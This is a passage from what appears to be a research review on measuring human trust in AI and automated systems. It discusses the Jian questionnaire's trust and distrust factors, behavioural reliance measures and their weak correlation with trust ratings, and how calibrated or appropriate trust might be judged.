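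The two scores correlated at −.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with the −.95 in the original work, but that figure describes words rather than people's ratings, so the two do not conflict. The −.70 may also overstate how strongly trust and distrust are related among users of one system. The good videos raised trust and lowered distrust, which strengthened the negative correlation across the whole sample. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes gives a correlation of only about −.5 among people who saw the same quality of performance.

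Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, which also suggests that distrust is not simply trust reversed. If it were, the two scores would have equal and opposite correlations with any other variable.

The two factors may also result from how the items are worded. All five distrust items are unfavourable to the system, while six of the seven trust items are favourable (the other is about familiarity). Some people misread unfavourable statements or answer them carelessly, and this alone can make those items group together. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that theory gives independent grounds for separating trust from distrust.

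The items also differ in content. Several distrust items concern deceit and harm, while several trust items concern competence. A system can be unreliable without being deceptive, as a pocket calculator with a faulty key is. Researchers could test whether wording or content produces the two factors by adding the item "The system is unreliable," which is worded negatively but concerns competence. Wording would be the likelier cause if answers to it grouped with those about deceit, and content would be if they grouped with those about reliability.

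### How one average can hide two attitudes

Two hypothetical respondents show how a single score can hide differences between people. Asha has barely tried a chatbot and has no strong view of it. She gives 2 to all seven trust items, 1 to four of the distrust items and 2 to the fifth. Ben uses the chatbot every day to draft letters but has caught it inventing references. He gives 5 to every trust item, 5 to three of the distrust items and 6 to the other two.

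| | Average of trust items | Average of distrust items | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Ben | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

Asha's trust answers add up to 14 and her reversed distrust answers to 34, while Ben's add up to 35 and 13. Both totals are 48, so both score 4.

This matters for research on explanations, because a good explanation may reveal both an AI system's strengths and its weaknesses. If it raised the sum of someone's trust answers and the sum of their distrust answers by five points each, their single score would not change. A researcher who looked only at that score would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

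Separate trust and distrust scores show that Ben has mixed views, but not how his views differ by task. He might report high trust and low distrust if asked only about letters, and the reverse if asked only about references. So a case like Ben's is a good reason to report two scores or to ask about each task separately, but it doesn't prove that trust and distrust are separate constructs.

### Whether scores follow the quality of the system

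The best evidence for the scale is that scores change with the system. In the videos, the average trust score was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. The good and bad cars scored 4.10 and 2.06, respectively. Distrust scores were higher for the bad systems.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) found the same with written stories. In each of two studies, 270 people read about one AI application, such as an assistant that recommends mobile phone plans. In one bad version, the assistant's top recommendation had poor reception and left the customer stuck in a six-month contract, and in another, the assistant put sponsored plans first without disclosing it. In the good versions, it listed the best plans for the customer. For every application, people who read a good version gave higher scores than people who read a bad one, by between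 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations, which is a very large difference.

A trust scale must pass this test to be useful, but the test is easy. The good and bad systems were so different that a single question about the system's quality would probably have separated them too. In an experiment on explanations, everyone usually works with the same system and only some people see explanations. Any difference in attitude is likely to be much smaller, and these studies do not show that the scale would detect it.

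McGrath and colleagues also tested convergent validity. They predicted that people who trusted the AI application more would also be more ready to trust machines and other people in general. The prediction about machines mostly held, though in the study of performance it held consistently only for the good versions. The prediction about people mostly failed. By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, this failure could be evidence against either the scale or the theory. McGrath and colleagues suspect the theory, since nobody seems to have established that a readiness to trust people carries over to AI. That is plausible, but if researchers always blame the theory when a prediction fails, successful predictions are weak evidence for the scale.

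To test criterion validity, the researchers asked people whether they would follow the system's recommendation. Trust scores, demographic details, general readiness to trust and the version of the story together accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in the answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people reported their trust and their intentions in the same short survey, about a system they had only read about. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act as they intend.

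Which answers measure trust also depends on how trust is defined. Wisniewski and colleagues define it as an intention. By that definition, the questions about following recommendations would measure trust, and the Jian scale would measure something that comes before it. Seven of the scale's twelve statements describe the system, and the others describe the respondent's confidence, suspicion and similar states. None is about whether the respondent is willing to depend on the system when they have something to lose. The scale is therefore closer to Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, though it mixes the attitude with the beliefs that are supposed to shape it.

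McGrath and colleagues judged the scale valid and calculated one average from all twelve items, although their analysis found two factors. The two-factor model fitted their second set of data (CFI = .96, RMSEA = .09) about as well as it had fitted Scharowski and colleagues' data. They defend the single average by citing the scale's high internal consistency (alpha = .94), but alpha can also be high for a scale that measures two things. They also suggest that the reversed items may have produced the two factors, or that both factors may reflect a broader attitude of trust. Both explanations are possible, but their data do not show that either is correct.

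### When two trust scales disagree

If two scales measure the same construct, their scores should correlate strongly. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared the Jian scale with one that Chancey and colleagues had adapted to Lee and See's theory. The Chancey scale has separate items about a machine's performance, process and purpose. The data came from four earlier experiments in which 129 students used a simple flight simulator with an imperfect automatic alarm.

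Yamani and colleagues found that the Jian and Chancey scales were only weakly related. Trust scores on the Jian scale predicted all three parts of the Chancey scale to a small or moderate degree, and distrust scores predicted none of them.

The choice of scale had already affected the conclusions of the original experiments. In one, some students handled two tasks at once and others handled three. The students with three tasks reported more trust in the alarm on the Jian scale, but not on the Chancey scale.

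The sample was small for such a complicated analysis, and one of the researchers had created the Chancey scale. Other comparisons have been more favourable to the Jian scale. In the video study, for example, its trust score correlated at .85 with a questionnaire about trust in the particular situation.

The design of the studies may explain part of the contrast. Scharowski and colleagues combined ratings of very good and very bad systems, so any two measures that respond to quality would correlate. The students in the simulator all used the same kind of alarm, so their ratings varied mainly because of differences between people and between tasks. Two scales can both rate one machine as more trustworthy than another and still rank users differently by how much they trust a machine.

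### What else affects the answers

The printed Jian scale puts all five distrust items, including those about deceit and harm, before the seven trust items, and earlier questions can influence how people answer later ones. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found evidence that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. This skew may cancel out when researchers compare two groups that fill in the same form, but it makes a single group's score hard to interpret.

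The unequal numbers of items also add a small bias. Someone who ticks 7 for every statement without reading calls the system both deceptive and trustworthy. Their trust answers add up to 49 and their reversed distrust answers to 5, so their average score is 4.5 and they appear slightly trusting, because the midpoint of the scale is 4.

Some questionnaire statements may not make sense for a machine. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark and colleagues let people mark items from several trust questionnaires as not applicable. After seeing a robot in a fire evacuation, participants marked some items, such as one calling the robot "principled", as not applicable to that robot or to robots in general. The rate differed when the scenario was a game with a humanoid robot.

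The Jian scale has similar items about deceit and integrity, but no "not applicable" option. A person who thinks a car's autopilot can be neither honest nor dishonest may tick 1 for both. Once the deceit score is reversed, that answer counts as the strongest possible trust and the integrity answer as the weakest, though both express the same thought.

Jian and colleagues kept the word "familiarity" because earlier questionnaires had used it, even though their first group of students had judged it unrelated to trust. The larger group later placed it among the five words closest to trust in automated systems. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, however, answers to the familiarity item correlated with the rest of the scale at only .33 to .39, the lowest correlations for any item. We would expect this if people can know a system well and think badly of it.

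Vereschak and colleagues estimated that more than half of the publications they surveyed modified the original questionnaire, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Even small changes can matter, because what a technology is called affects how people judge it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Jian scale, warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undo its validation. Strictly speaking, Scharowski and colleagues' results apply only to the version that says "the AI".

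Many researchers write their own questions instead of using an existing scale. Kohn and colleagues (2021) counted 30 separate scales for aspects of trust in technology, and they criticise the use of unvalidated custom measures. Many of these measures have only one question, so researchers cannot separate trust from distrust or check whether items agree with one another.

Even a sound scale cannot measure trust if participants have nothing to lose, so Vereschak and colleagues recommend giving them a stake in the task. In the video study, viewers rated the risk in the scene at 89 out of 100 for the bad car and 8 for the good chatbot, but they were not in danger from the car and did not need the chatbot's answers. The readers in McGrath and colleagues' study likewise saw some risk in the stories but did not face it themselves. Their answers may be reasonable forecasts of how much they would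 trust such systems, or just judgements of the systems' quality.

### Shorter and more specialised scales

Answering twelve questions interrupts a task, so researchers typically use the Jian scale only at the end. This makes it hard to track how trust changes, for instance after a system's first mistake. McGrath and colleagues therefore made a three-item version, in which respondents report whether they are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it.

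McGrath and colleagues tested the short version in two further studies with 182 and 180 people. About half of the participants answered the short version and the rest answered the full scale. For the phone-plan assistant, average scores on the short version were 2.66 after a story of bad performance and 5.22 after one of good performance. The full scale gave a smaller difference, from 3.45 to 5.05. The short version also predicted intentions to use the assistant about as well as the full scale did, partly because a strong correlation with intentions was one of the criteria for choosing its items.

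All three questions come from the trust side of the scale, so if Ben answered them as before, he would score 5 and his distrust would not appear in the results. None of them concerns integrity, yet scores still fell when the assistant hid its sponsorship. People who learn something bad about a system seem to lower their answers in general, so a low score does not show what they object to. Researchers can use the short version to notice that an attitude has changed, but they need other questions to find out why.

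Other researchers have written scales for one kind of AI. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)* that questionnaires about technology in general do not capture trust in a piece of medical advice. They generated candidate items with an AI system, had ten experts and thirty lay people assess them, and tested the scale on 385 people in the United Kingdom who received AI advice about symptoms. The final version has ten items and gives separate scores for trust and distrust, each covering thoughts and feelings. The two-factor model fitted well, with a CFI of .98 and an RMSEA of .07.

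Scores on the health scale correlated with those on the Jian scale at .67 for trust and −.66 for distrust. The two scales overlap considerably but are not interchangeable. A specialised scale can cover what matters in its field, but researchers cannot use it to compare a medical chatbot with an autopilot. Each new scale also adds to the number they have to choose from.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, classes the full and short Jian scales as measures of people's beliefs and judgements. Neither gives direct evidence that a person can do a task correctly. Trust scores do not reliably predict what a person will do with advice either. Kopka and colleagues also recorded how far participants relied on the AI's advice about their symptoms. Reliance correlated with trust scores at only .37, so differences in trust scores accounted for about 14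 per cent of the variation in reliance.

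## What following the system's advice shows about trust

Researchers can watch what people do with a system instead of asking whether they trust it. People who trust a system should follow its advice more, hand more work over to it and check it less. A computer can log all of this without interrupting anyone, and a bad decision can have real consequences, unlike a careless answer on a questionnaire. Many researchers therefore use this behaviour, called reliance, as a measure of trust. This works only if trust is the main reason people rely on a system.

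### How researchers measure reliance

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Cases where the final decision matches the advice / all cases | A doctor's diagnosis matches the program's in 80 of 100 cases: .80 |
| Switch fraction | Cases where the person changes to the advice / cases where their first answer differed from it | The doctor first disagreed in 25 cases and changed in 5: .20 |
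| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) | A buyer values a house at £200,000, sees advice of £300,000 and settles on £225,000: .25 |
| Delegation rate | Tasks handed to the system / tasks the person could have handed over | A pilot gives the autopilot 6 of 8 landings: .75 |
| Checking rate | Cases where the person inspects the system's work or evidence / all cases | A lawyer opens the cited judgment for 3 of 10 answers: .30 |

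Many studies call these behaviours "dependence" or, when a person accepts a recommendation, "compliance".

The first two measures can give very different pictures of the same person. Suppose nobody abandons an answer that the system agrees with. If *a* is the share of cases in which the person's first answer already matched the advice, and *s* is the switch fraction, then:

agreement fraction = *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*

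The doctor in the table has *a* = .75 and *s* = .20, which gives a score of .80. A second doctor who matches the program in half the cases at first, then switches to its answer in 60 per cent of the rest, also scores .80. The first doctor switched 5 times because of the program, and the second switched 30 times.

The average weight of advice can also be misleading, because it is .5 whether everyone moves halfway towards the advice or half the group adopts it completely and the other half ignores it.

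A high score on one measure of trust also does not guarantee a high score on another. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would use in various situations, if any. Participants rejected all three in 12 per cent of choices about consulting an adviser and 38 per cent of choices about letting one act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a person who readily takes a system's advice may still refuse to delegate to it.

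### What else makes people follow advice

A researcher who infers trust from reliance assumes that people follow advice because they trust its source. This assumption fails for a clerk who is ordered to follow a program, for a student who has only a chatbot to turn to at 2 a.m., and in several less obvious cases.

People who follow a system's advice may already have agreed with it. In *Why not both?* (2023), Papantonis and Belle asked participants to rate how far they had relied on a model's prediction. In 29 per cent of the trials in which person and model agreed, the rating was below 3 out of 7, so in those trials participants had mostly followed their own judgement. Papantonis and Belle consider switching to the model's prediction a stronger sign of reliance than agreement, but they warn against treating either as trust. When participants switched, their reliance ratings were 33 per cent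 higher than in other trials, while their trust ratings were only about 6 per cent higher.

People may also follow advice because they doubt themselves. In the first of three experiments in Patton's *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), a simulated warehouse job, people used automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. If use depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence, someone who trusts a system less may rely on it more than someone who trusts it more. For example, a person who rates the system 4 out of 10 and themselves 2 may use it, while a person who rates the system 8 and themselves 9 does the work by hand.

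A heavy workload can have the same effect. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators handle four simulated flight tasks at once. The aviators could switch on automation for any task, and the system sometimes prompted them to do so. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high, and they delegated some types of task much more than others. Their trust scores on the Jian scale did not predict how often they delegated, how often they accepted prompts, or how long they left the automation on. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, though it did detect the effects of workload and task type.

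Whether people check a system's advice also depends on how much effort checking takes. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click, without leaving the page, and 64 per cent opened both for every claim. In earlier experiments with links to outside websites, people clicked only about 10 to 28 per cent of the time. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the lower click rates alone don't show that participants in the earlier experiments trusted their systems more.

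Warren and colleagues also gave two of their three groups written explanations. In those groups, 55 and 57 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 83 per cent in the group without explanations. The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, although a researcher who treated checking as a sign of distrust would conclude that the explanations had made people much more trusting. The explanations quoted from the documents, so they may have saved people the trouble of opening them.

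Inferring trust from reliance is a particular problem in research on explanations. Even if an experiment shows that an explanation changed people's reliance on a system, the change may not have come from trust. For example, a tenant who confirms a chatbot's reasons in the inspection report can accept its answer without trusting the chatbot.

### How closely trust ratings and reliance go together

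If trust were the main cause of reliance, people who rated their trust higher would usually rely more on the system. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation that had measured both. They found that the correlation between the two across people was "quite low" on average, and concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

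A review of the same question in Patton's dissertation found an average correlation of .15, which means that differences in trust account for about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. The average comes from 25 correlations in ten publications, and weighting them by the number of participants raises it only to about .16. The individual correlations range from −.23 to .71, but the highest comes from a study of six people.

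The figure of .15 may be somewhat too low, because inconsistent measurement weakens any correlation and people's behaviour in a short experiment may be a poor sample of how they usually behave. If the trust ratings had a reliability of .9 and the records of behaviour only .5, a true correlation of .22 would appear as .15. But one study reported a significant correlation for one kind of reliance and gave no figure for another that was not significant, which would push the average up. Neither correction would make trust ratings a good guide to what a particular person will do.

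Trust was more closely related to how much people checked the automation. In three studies that tracked people's eyes, those who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −.31. In a fourth study, where people had to click to see more information, those who trusted the automation more clicked more often (.35). Looking at a display and asking for more information are both forms of checking, so the result depends on which one researchers count.

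A more recent paper, *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), reported similar results from two experiments in which people steered a simulated ship with advice on how to avoid collisions. In both, the correlations between trust and compliance were fairly low. On harder problems, however, the aid made more mistakes and people followed it less, apparently because they trusted it less. The researchers had expected people to rely on the aid more when a problem was hard.

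Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied how often the automation was right. Greater accuracy increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. So trust and dependence rise together when a system becomes more accurate, even though they barely correlate across people who use the same system. A researcher who used dependence to measure trust in these experiments would get the direction of the change right but underestimate its size.

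Behaviour can also change while trust ratings stay the same. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. Participants answered, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. The switch fraction tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Participants rated their trust every ten images, and these ratings did not change significantly in either group.

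People followed a better aid more without trusting it more, possibly because an aid's accuracy affects which cases they and the aid disagree on. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time alone will be wrong in only 30 per cent of their disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, but in all of their disagreements with a perfect aid. If people tend to feel less sure of their wrong answers, they will switch to the aid's answer more often when the aid is better, even if their opinion of it never changes.

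### Studies that find a closer link

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, report much higher correlations, of .80 to .95, between participants' trust in a simulated AI assistant and whether they switched to its answer the next time they disagreed with it. The participants were members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems with the assistant. After every problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

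These figures aren't comparable with Patton's .15. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust rating and correlated the ratings with each group's switch fraction. This removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the switch fraction rises steadily from 30 per cent at a trust rating of 0 to 70 per cent at a rating of 10, with equally many decisions at each rating. The correlation between ratings and switch fractions is then 1, but the correlation between ratings and individual decisions is about .25.

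Trust still had a substantial effect in the study's data. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of the correct diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 40 per cent at other times. The study may have found a clear link because it measured trust in this assistant on this task shortly before the next decision, whereas most other studies measure trust once, at the end.

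But more than trust probably changed between problems. A participant who learns that the assistant was right and they were wrong has reason to think better of the assistant and worse of themselves, and either could make them switch next time. Srinivasan and Thomason did not vary trust independently of this feedback. They also tried to estimate people's trust from their past interactions with the assistant, mainly from how often it had been right. The best estimate correlated with reported trust at .51, and none of the methods identified moments of very high or very low trust well.

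In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues also found a correlation of .425 between participants' trust in the AI and how often they used its verdict, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in use. The correlation is close to the .37 that Kopka and colleagues found for health advice, and well above the average for automation.

But the same paper gives negative correlations between trust and use of the verdict within each of the three groups: −.35, −.17 and −.35. The overall correlation could be positive only if some groups trusted the system much more and also used the verdict much more, but the groups were similar on both measures. Their average trust ranged from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used the verdict for between 52 and 58 per cent of claims. Some of these correlations must therefore be wrong.

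The overall figure is probably correct, because it matches the paper's regression results. The three negative figures average −.29, the same as the paper's correlation between trust and the use of *evidence*. The researchers may have reported the wrong set of correlations for the groups.

Even if the .425 is correct, it does not show that trust caused the reliance. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after all eight decisions, so using the AI's verdicts may have affected their answers. In 1989 the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that dependence can increase trust, because people want to trust what they depend on. Four of the questionnaire's ten statements measured an intention to use or depend on the AI's information, such as "I would feel comfortable acting on the information given to me", so it is unsurprising that people who agreed with them also tended to rely on the AI.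 Participants also did not record a verdict of their own before seeing the AI's, so some may have used the AI's verdict only because they had read the documents and agreed with it.

### Reliance in everyday work

People often have more at stake in everyday use than in an experiment, and they use the same tool for longer. *Missing Pieces* (2024) is a field study of gig drivers who used an AI tool that gave estimates. The researchers compared a baseline design with three that showed the estimates in more detail or as ranges. They expected the more detailed estimates to increase trust and reliance, and the ranges to reduce both.

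| Design | Average trust | Average reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.16 | .32 |
| More detailed estimates | 3.08 | .60 |
| Ranges, first version | 3.52 | .50 |
| Ranges, second version | 2.77 | .59 |

The two designs with the lowest average trust had significantly higher reliance than the baseline. The differences in trust were not significant, so the study shows that a design can increase reliance without a detectable increase in trust, but not that these designs made drivers more distrustful. The reliance figures come from a daily survey, however, and drivers may not have reported their behaviour accurately.

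Programmers often use an AI tool's output before they have decided whether to trust it. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, found that they built trust afterwards, by reading the generated code, comparing it with alternatives and testing it. A researcher who measured reliance by logging accepted suggestions would count a developer as relying on the tool even if they had pasted in the code only to see whether it worked. Asking developers about their reliance has problems too, because those in the study consistently saw dependence on AI in other people but denied it in themselves.

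### Whether reliance is a form of trust

Some researchers regard reliance as trust expressed in behaviour. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn and colleagues sort existing measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological ones, treating all three as ways to measure the same thing. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, notes that reliance is "sometimes also referred to as trust behavior" and describes it as the result of a trusting attitude. Ranes and colleagues call their logs of automation use "behavioral trust outcomes", although they found no relationship between these outcomes and aviators' self-reported trust.

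One argument for this usage is that people may not know their own attitudes well, and questionnaires have the many faults described earlier. If a driver says that they distrust the autopilot but reads a book while it drives, their behaviour may seem better evidence of their attitude than what they say. Behaviour is also only one step from trust if trust is defined as an intention to depend on a system, as Wisniewski and colleagues define it.

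Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that reliance is a different construct from trust and should keep its own name, as Lee and See did. Researchers who measure only attitudes may wrongly assume that people will use a system, and those who measure only behaviour may wrongly assume that people trust it. Verí also recommends keeping trust and reliance separate.

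Scharowski and colleagues use two experiments on explanations to show how different measures of trust can produce results that seem to conflict. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI system. They defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the system's prediction, and reported that explanations increased it. Cheng and colleagues explained an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a questionnaire, and reported no effect. Both explanations could have increased reliance without changing attitudes, which would be consistent with both results.

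The case for using separate names for trust and following advice is stronger. A researcher who measures whether people follow a system's advice can report just that, whereas calling the result "trust" adds a claim about why they followed it. To support that claim, the researcher would have to record people's answers and confidence before they see the advice, give them something to lose and a real alternative to the system, and make checking equally easy for everyone. Otherwise, people may be following the advice for other reasons, just as a driver who reads a book while the autopilot is on may trust it or may be too tired to care.

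## When trust or reliance counts as appropriate

Whether trust or reliance is appropriate depends on the system as well as the person, so how often people follow a system's advice does not show whether they were right to follow it. A driver who leaves the autopilot on for a whole journey may have an excellent autopilot or may be overlooking the faults of a poor one.

### How trust can match a system

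Lee and See describe three properties of well-matched trust:

- Calibration is how closely a person's trust corresponds to what the system can do. People with too much trust may misuse a system, for example by leaving it unwatched, and people with too little may switch off a system that works.
- Resolution is how far trust changes when the system's capability changes. Someone who gives ratings of 6, 6.5 and 7 out of 10 to systems that are right in 50, 70 and 95 per cent of cases has trust with low resolution.
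- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. A driver's trust has high specificity if it is higher on motorways than at junctions and falls when heavy rain blinds the car's cameras.

Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be of little use. Suppose the chatbot Ben uses for letters and references gets 95 per cent of the letters right but only 45 per cent of the references, and he asks for equal numbers of each. If he expects it to be right 70 per cent of the time on either task, his expectation matches the overall average, but he will waste time checking letters and accept references that don't exist. If an explanation helped him learn the difference, it would improve the specificity of his trust, perhaps without changing his overall opinion of the chatbot.

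### What people trust a system to do, and why

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that people always trust an AI system to keep some "contract", meaning a behaviour that they expect of it in a particular context. For example, a contract may be that the system gives accurate answers, treats people of different races equally or keeps their data private. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the system if they believe that it can keep the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does.

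The idea of tying trust to a contract comes from philosophers, including Hawley, who defined trust in terms of commitments. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation. Tying trust to specific contracts also explains why a single trust rating can be hard to interpret. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, who expected his word processor to handle simple documents well and to crash on long ones. His trust was high for the first contract and low for the second, so an average of the two would not describe his trust in either.

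Even trust in a system's accuracy can be limited to certain kinds of cases. A credit-scoring system might be right about only half of all applicants, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that it is usually right about people with salaries and usually wrong about the self-employed, a loan officer has good reason to trust it about people with salaries, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

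On this account, trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A company with a large budget may produce both an accurate system and an attractive interface. If users trust the system because of the interface, their trust is unwarranted, even though the system is accurate. They would have trusted an inaccurate system with the same interface just as much.

Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted trust and calibrated trust as equivalent, but their own example suggests that they differ. The users' trust is calibrated because they trust the system as much as it deserves, but it isn't warranted because it would stay the same if the system changed. To test whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. A bigger change indicates that more of the trust is warranted.

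This is a good test of whether trust responds to a system's quality, but it does not show whether the level of trust is right. Someone who rates their trust in a poor system at 9 out of 10 and in an excellent one at 10 has responded in the right direction but still trusts the poor system far too much. The result also depends on what participants see. If researchers make a system worse at a kind of case that never comes up in the experiment, participants have no reason to lower their trust.

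Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from seeing how a system reasons, and extrinsic when it comes from evidence of its results. A patient's trust in a doctor may be intrinsic if the doctor cites respected studies, or extrinsic if the doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. Explanations can produce intrinsic trust only if users correctly understand how the system reasons and find that this fits their idea of good reasoning. A layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree for diagnosing a disease without knowing whether the steps make medical sense. An expert may see that the same steps are foolish and trust the system less. Jacovi and colleagues count this as a success because the distrust is warranted.

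### Why higher trust may not be a success

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that a higher trust score for one explanation than another is meaningless unless the researchers also know how trustworthy the system is. Researchers usually explain a system to participants, ask them to fill in a trust scale, and treat a higher score as a good result and a lower one as a failure. But they usually have no way of knowing whether participants should trust the system.

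Suppose that researchers test two explanations on a good system and a bad one, and get these average ratings out of 7:

| | Trust in the good system | Trust in the bad system |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Explanation A | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Explanation B | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Explanation B is better because it helps people tell the systems apart. But researchers who tested only the good system would find no difference between the two explanations. Researchers who averaged the ratings across both systems would prefer A, which averages 5.5 against B's 4.0, and would conclude that B had reduced trust.

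Miller therefore recommends that researchers vary how trustworthy the system is, for instance by adding random errors to a classifier. In one design used by Huber and colleagues, participants get to know two AI agents of different quality, with or without explanations. They then choose which agent will do each of a series of tasks, without seeing its answers. If the explanations work, participants who saw them should choose the better agent more often. In another design, participants get to know a single agent and choose between relying on it and doing the task themselves.

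Both designs give participants a real decision, and Miller also requires that they have something to lose if they choose badly. But a choice between two agents shows only which one a participant prefers. Someone who picks the better agent every time may still greatly overestimate both. Letting participants do the task themselves adds another alternative to the agent, but their choices then also depend on how well they think they can do the task.

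The objection affects how to read *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, in which Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies. They found a correlation of about .2 between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust. This is weak by the paper's own scale, though they call it "moderate" in the abstract, and it means that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. The results varied widely, and about 78 per cent of the variation between them reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published variance suggests that the true correlation in a new study could lie between about 0 and .4.

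Explanations barely increase trust on average, but they may still do good. If the 90 studies included both good and bad systems, explanations that worked perfectly would have raised trust in the good ones and lowered it in the bad ones. The average effect could then be small, with large differences between studies. The same results would appear if explanations affected people haphazardly. The average can't separate these possibilities because it doesn't account for how much trust each system deserved. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who point out that systems people can understand may also produce distrust. They advise designers to concentrate on making systems trustworthy, since designers control that more directly than what users think.

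### Why appropriate trust is hard to score

Researchers can use Miller's remedy to check whether trust moves in the right direction. A score for how well a person's trust matches a system's trustworthiness would be more useful, but the two have no common unit of measurement.

For example, users give a system that answers yes or no an average trust rating of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the system is right in 80 per cent of cases. Their rating is 70 per cent of the way up the scale, below the system's 80 per cent accuracy, so they seem to trust it too little. But a system that answered at random would be right half the time and would deserve no trust. If 50 per cent accuracy counts as zero, 80 per cent is only 60 per cent of the way to perfect accuracy, and the same users seem to trust the system too much.

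A trust rating can't be converted into a level of accuracy, because the questionnaire doesn't tie one to the other. The trust a system deserves also depends on what happens when it is wrong. An accuracy of 80 per cent might be plenty for recommending films but far too low for calculating drug doses.

Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, propose that users' trust in a model should not exceed its accuracy. The two can be compared because trust here means the share of the model's predictions that the user agrees with. This makes trust a kind of behaviour, and a user can follow the rule while relying on the model badly. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 predictions right, a user who accepts 60 of the correct predictions and all 20 wrong ones has accepted 80%, which equals the model's accuracy.

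Löfström and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, in which users should recognise which predictions are right and which are wrong. None of the 15 surveys they reviewed on how to evaluate explanations gave a threshold for an acceptable level of appropriate trust. Researchers can therefore report that one explanation produced a higher level of appropriate trust than another, but not whether either level was high enough.

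Researchers could instead ask people what percentage of the system's answers will be right. Their estimates could be compared directly with the system's actual accuracy to see who is overconfident in it. But the estimates would not show whether people expect the system to treat them fairly, or whether they are willing to depend on it when a mistake would hurt them.

Even with a common unit, someone would have to know how trustworthy the system is in the situation where people use it. Developers usually measure accuracy on a set of test cases. Jacovi and colleagues point out that this accuracy is a guide to real use only if the test cases resemble real ones, conditions don't change over time, and the measure captures what people expect of the system. A medical classifier may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others. Fairness is harder still to assess, because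 it has several mathematical definitions and no system can satisfy them all.

In some uses there may be nothing to compare the system's output with. Park and colleagues note that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If a chatbot advises someone to leave their partner, researchers can record whether the person did so and how much they trusted the chatbot, but they cannot mark the advice as right or wrong.

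### When following advice is appropriate

Reliance is easier to score than trust when a task has right answers, because both the advice and the person's decision can be marked right or wrong. Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. But whether it is reasonable to expect this of people depends on the kind of mistakes the system makes.

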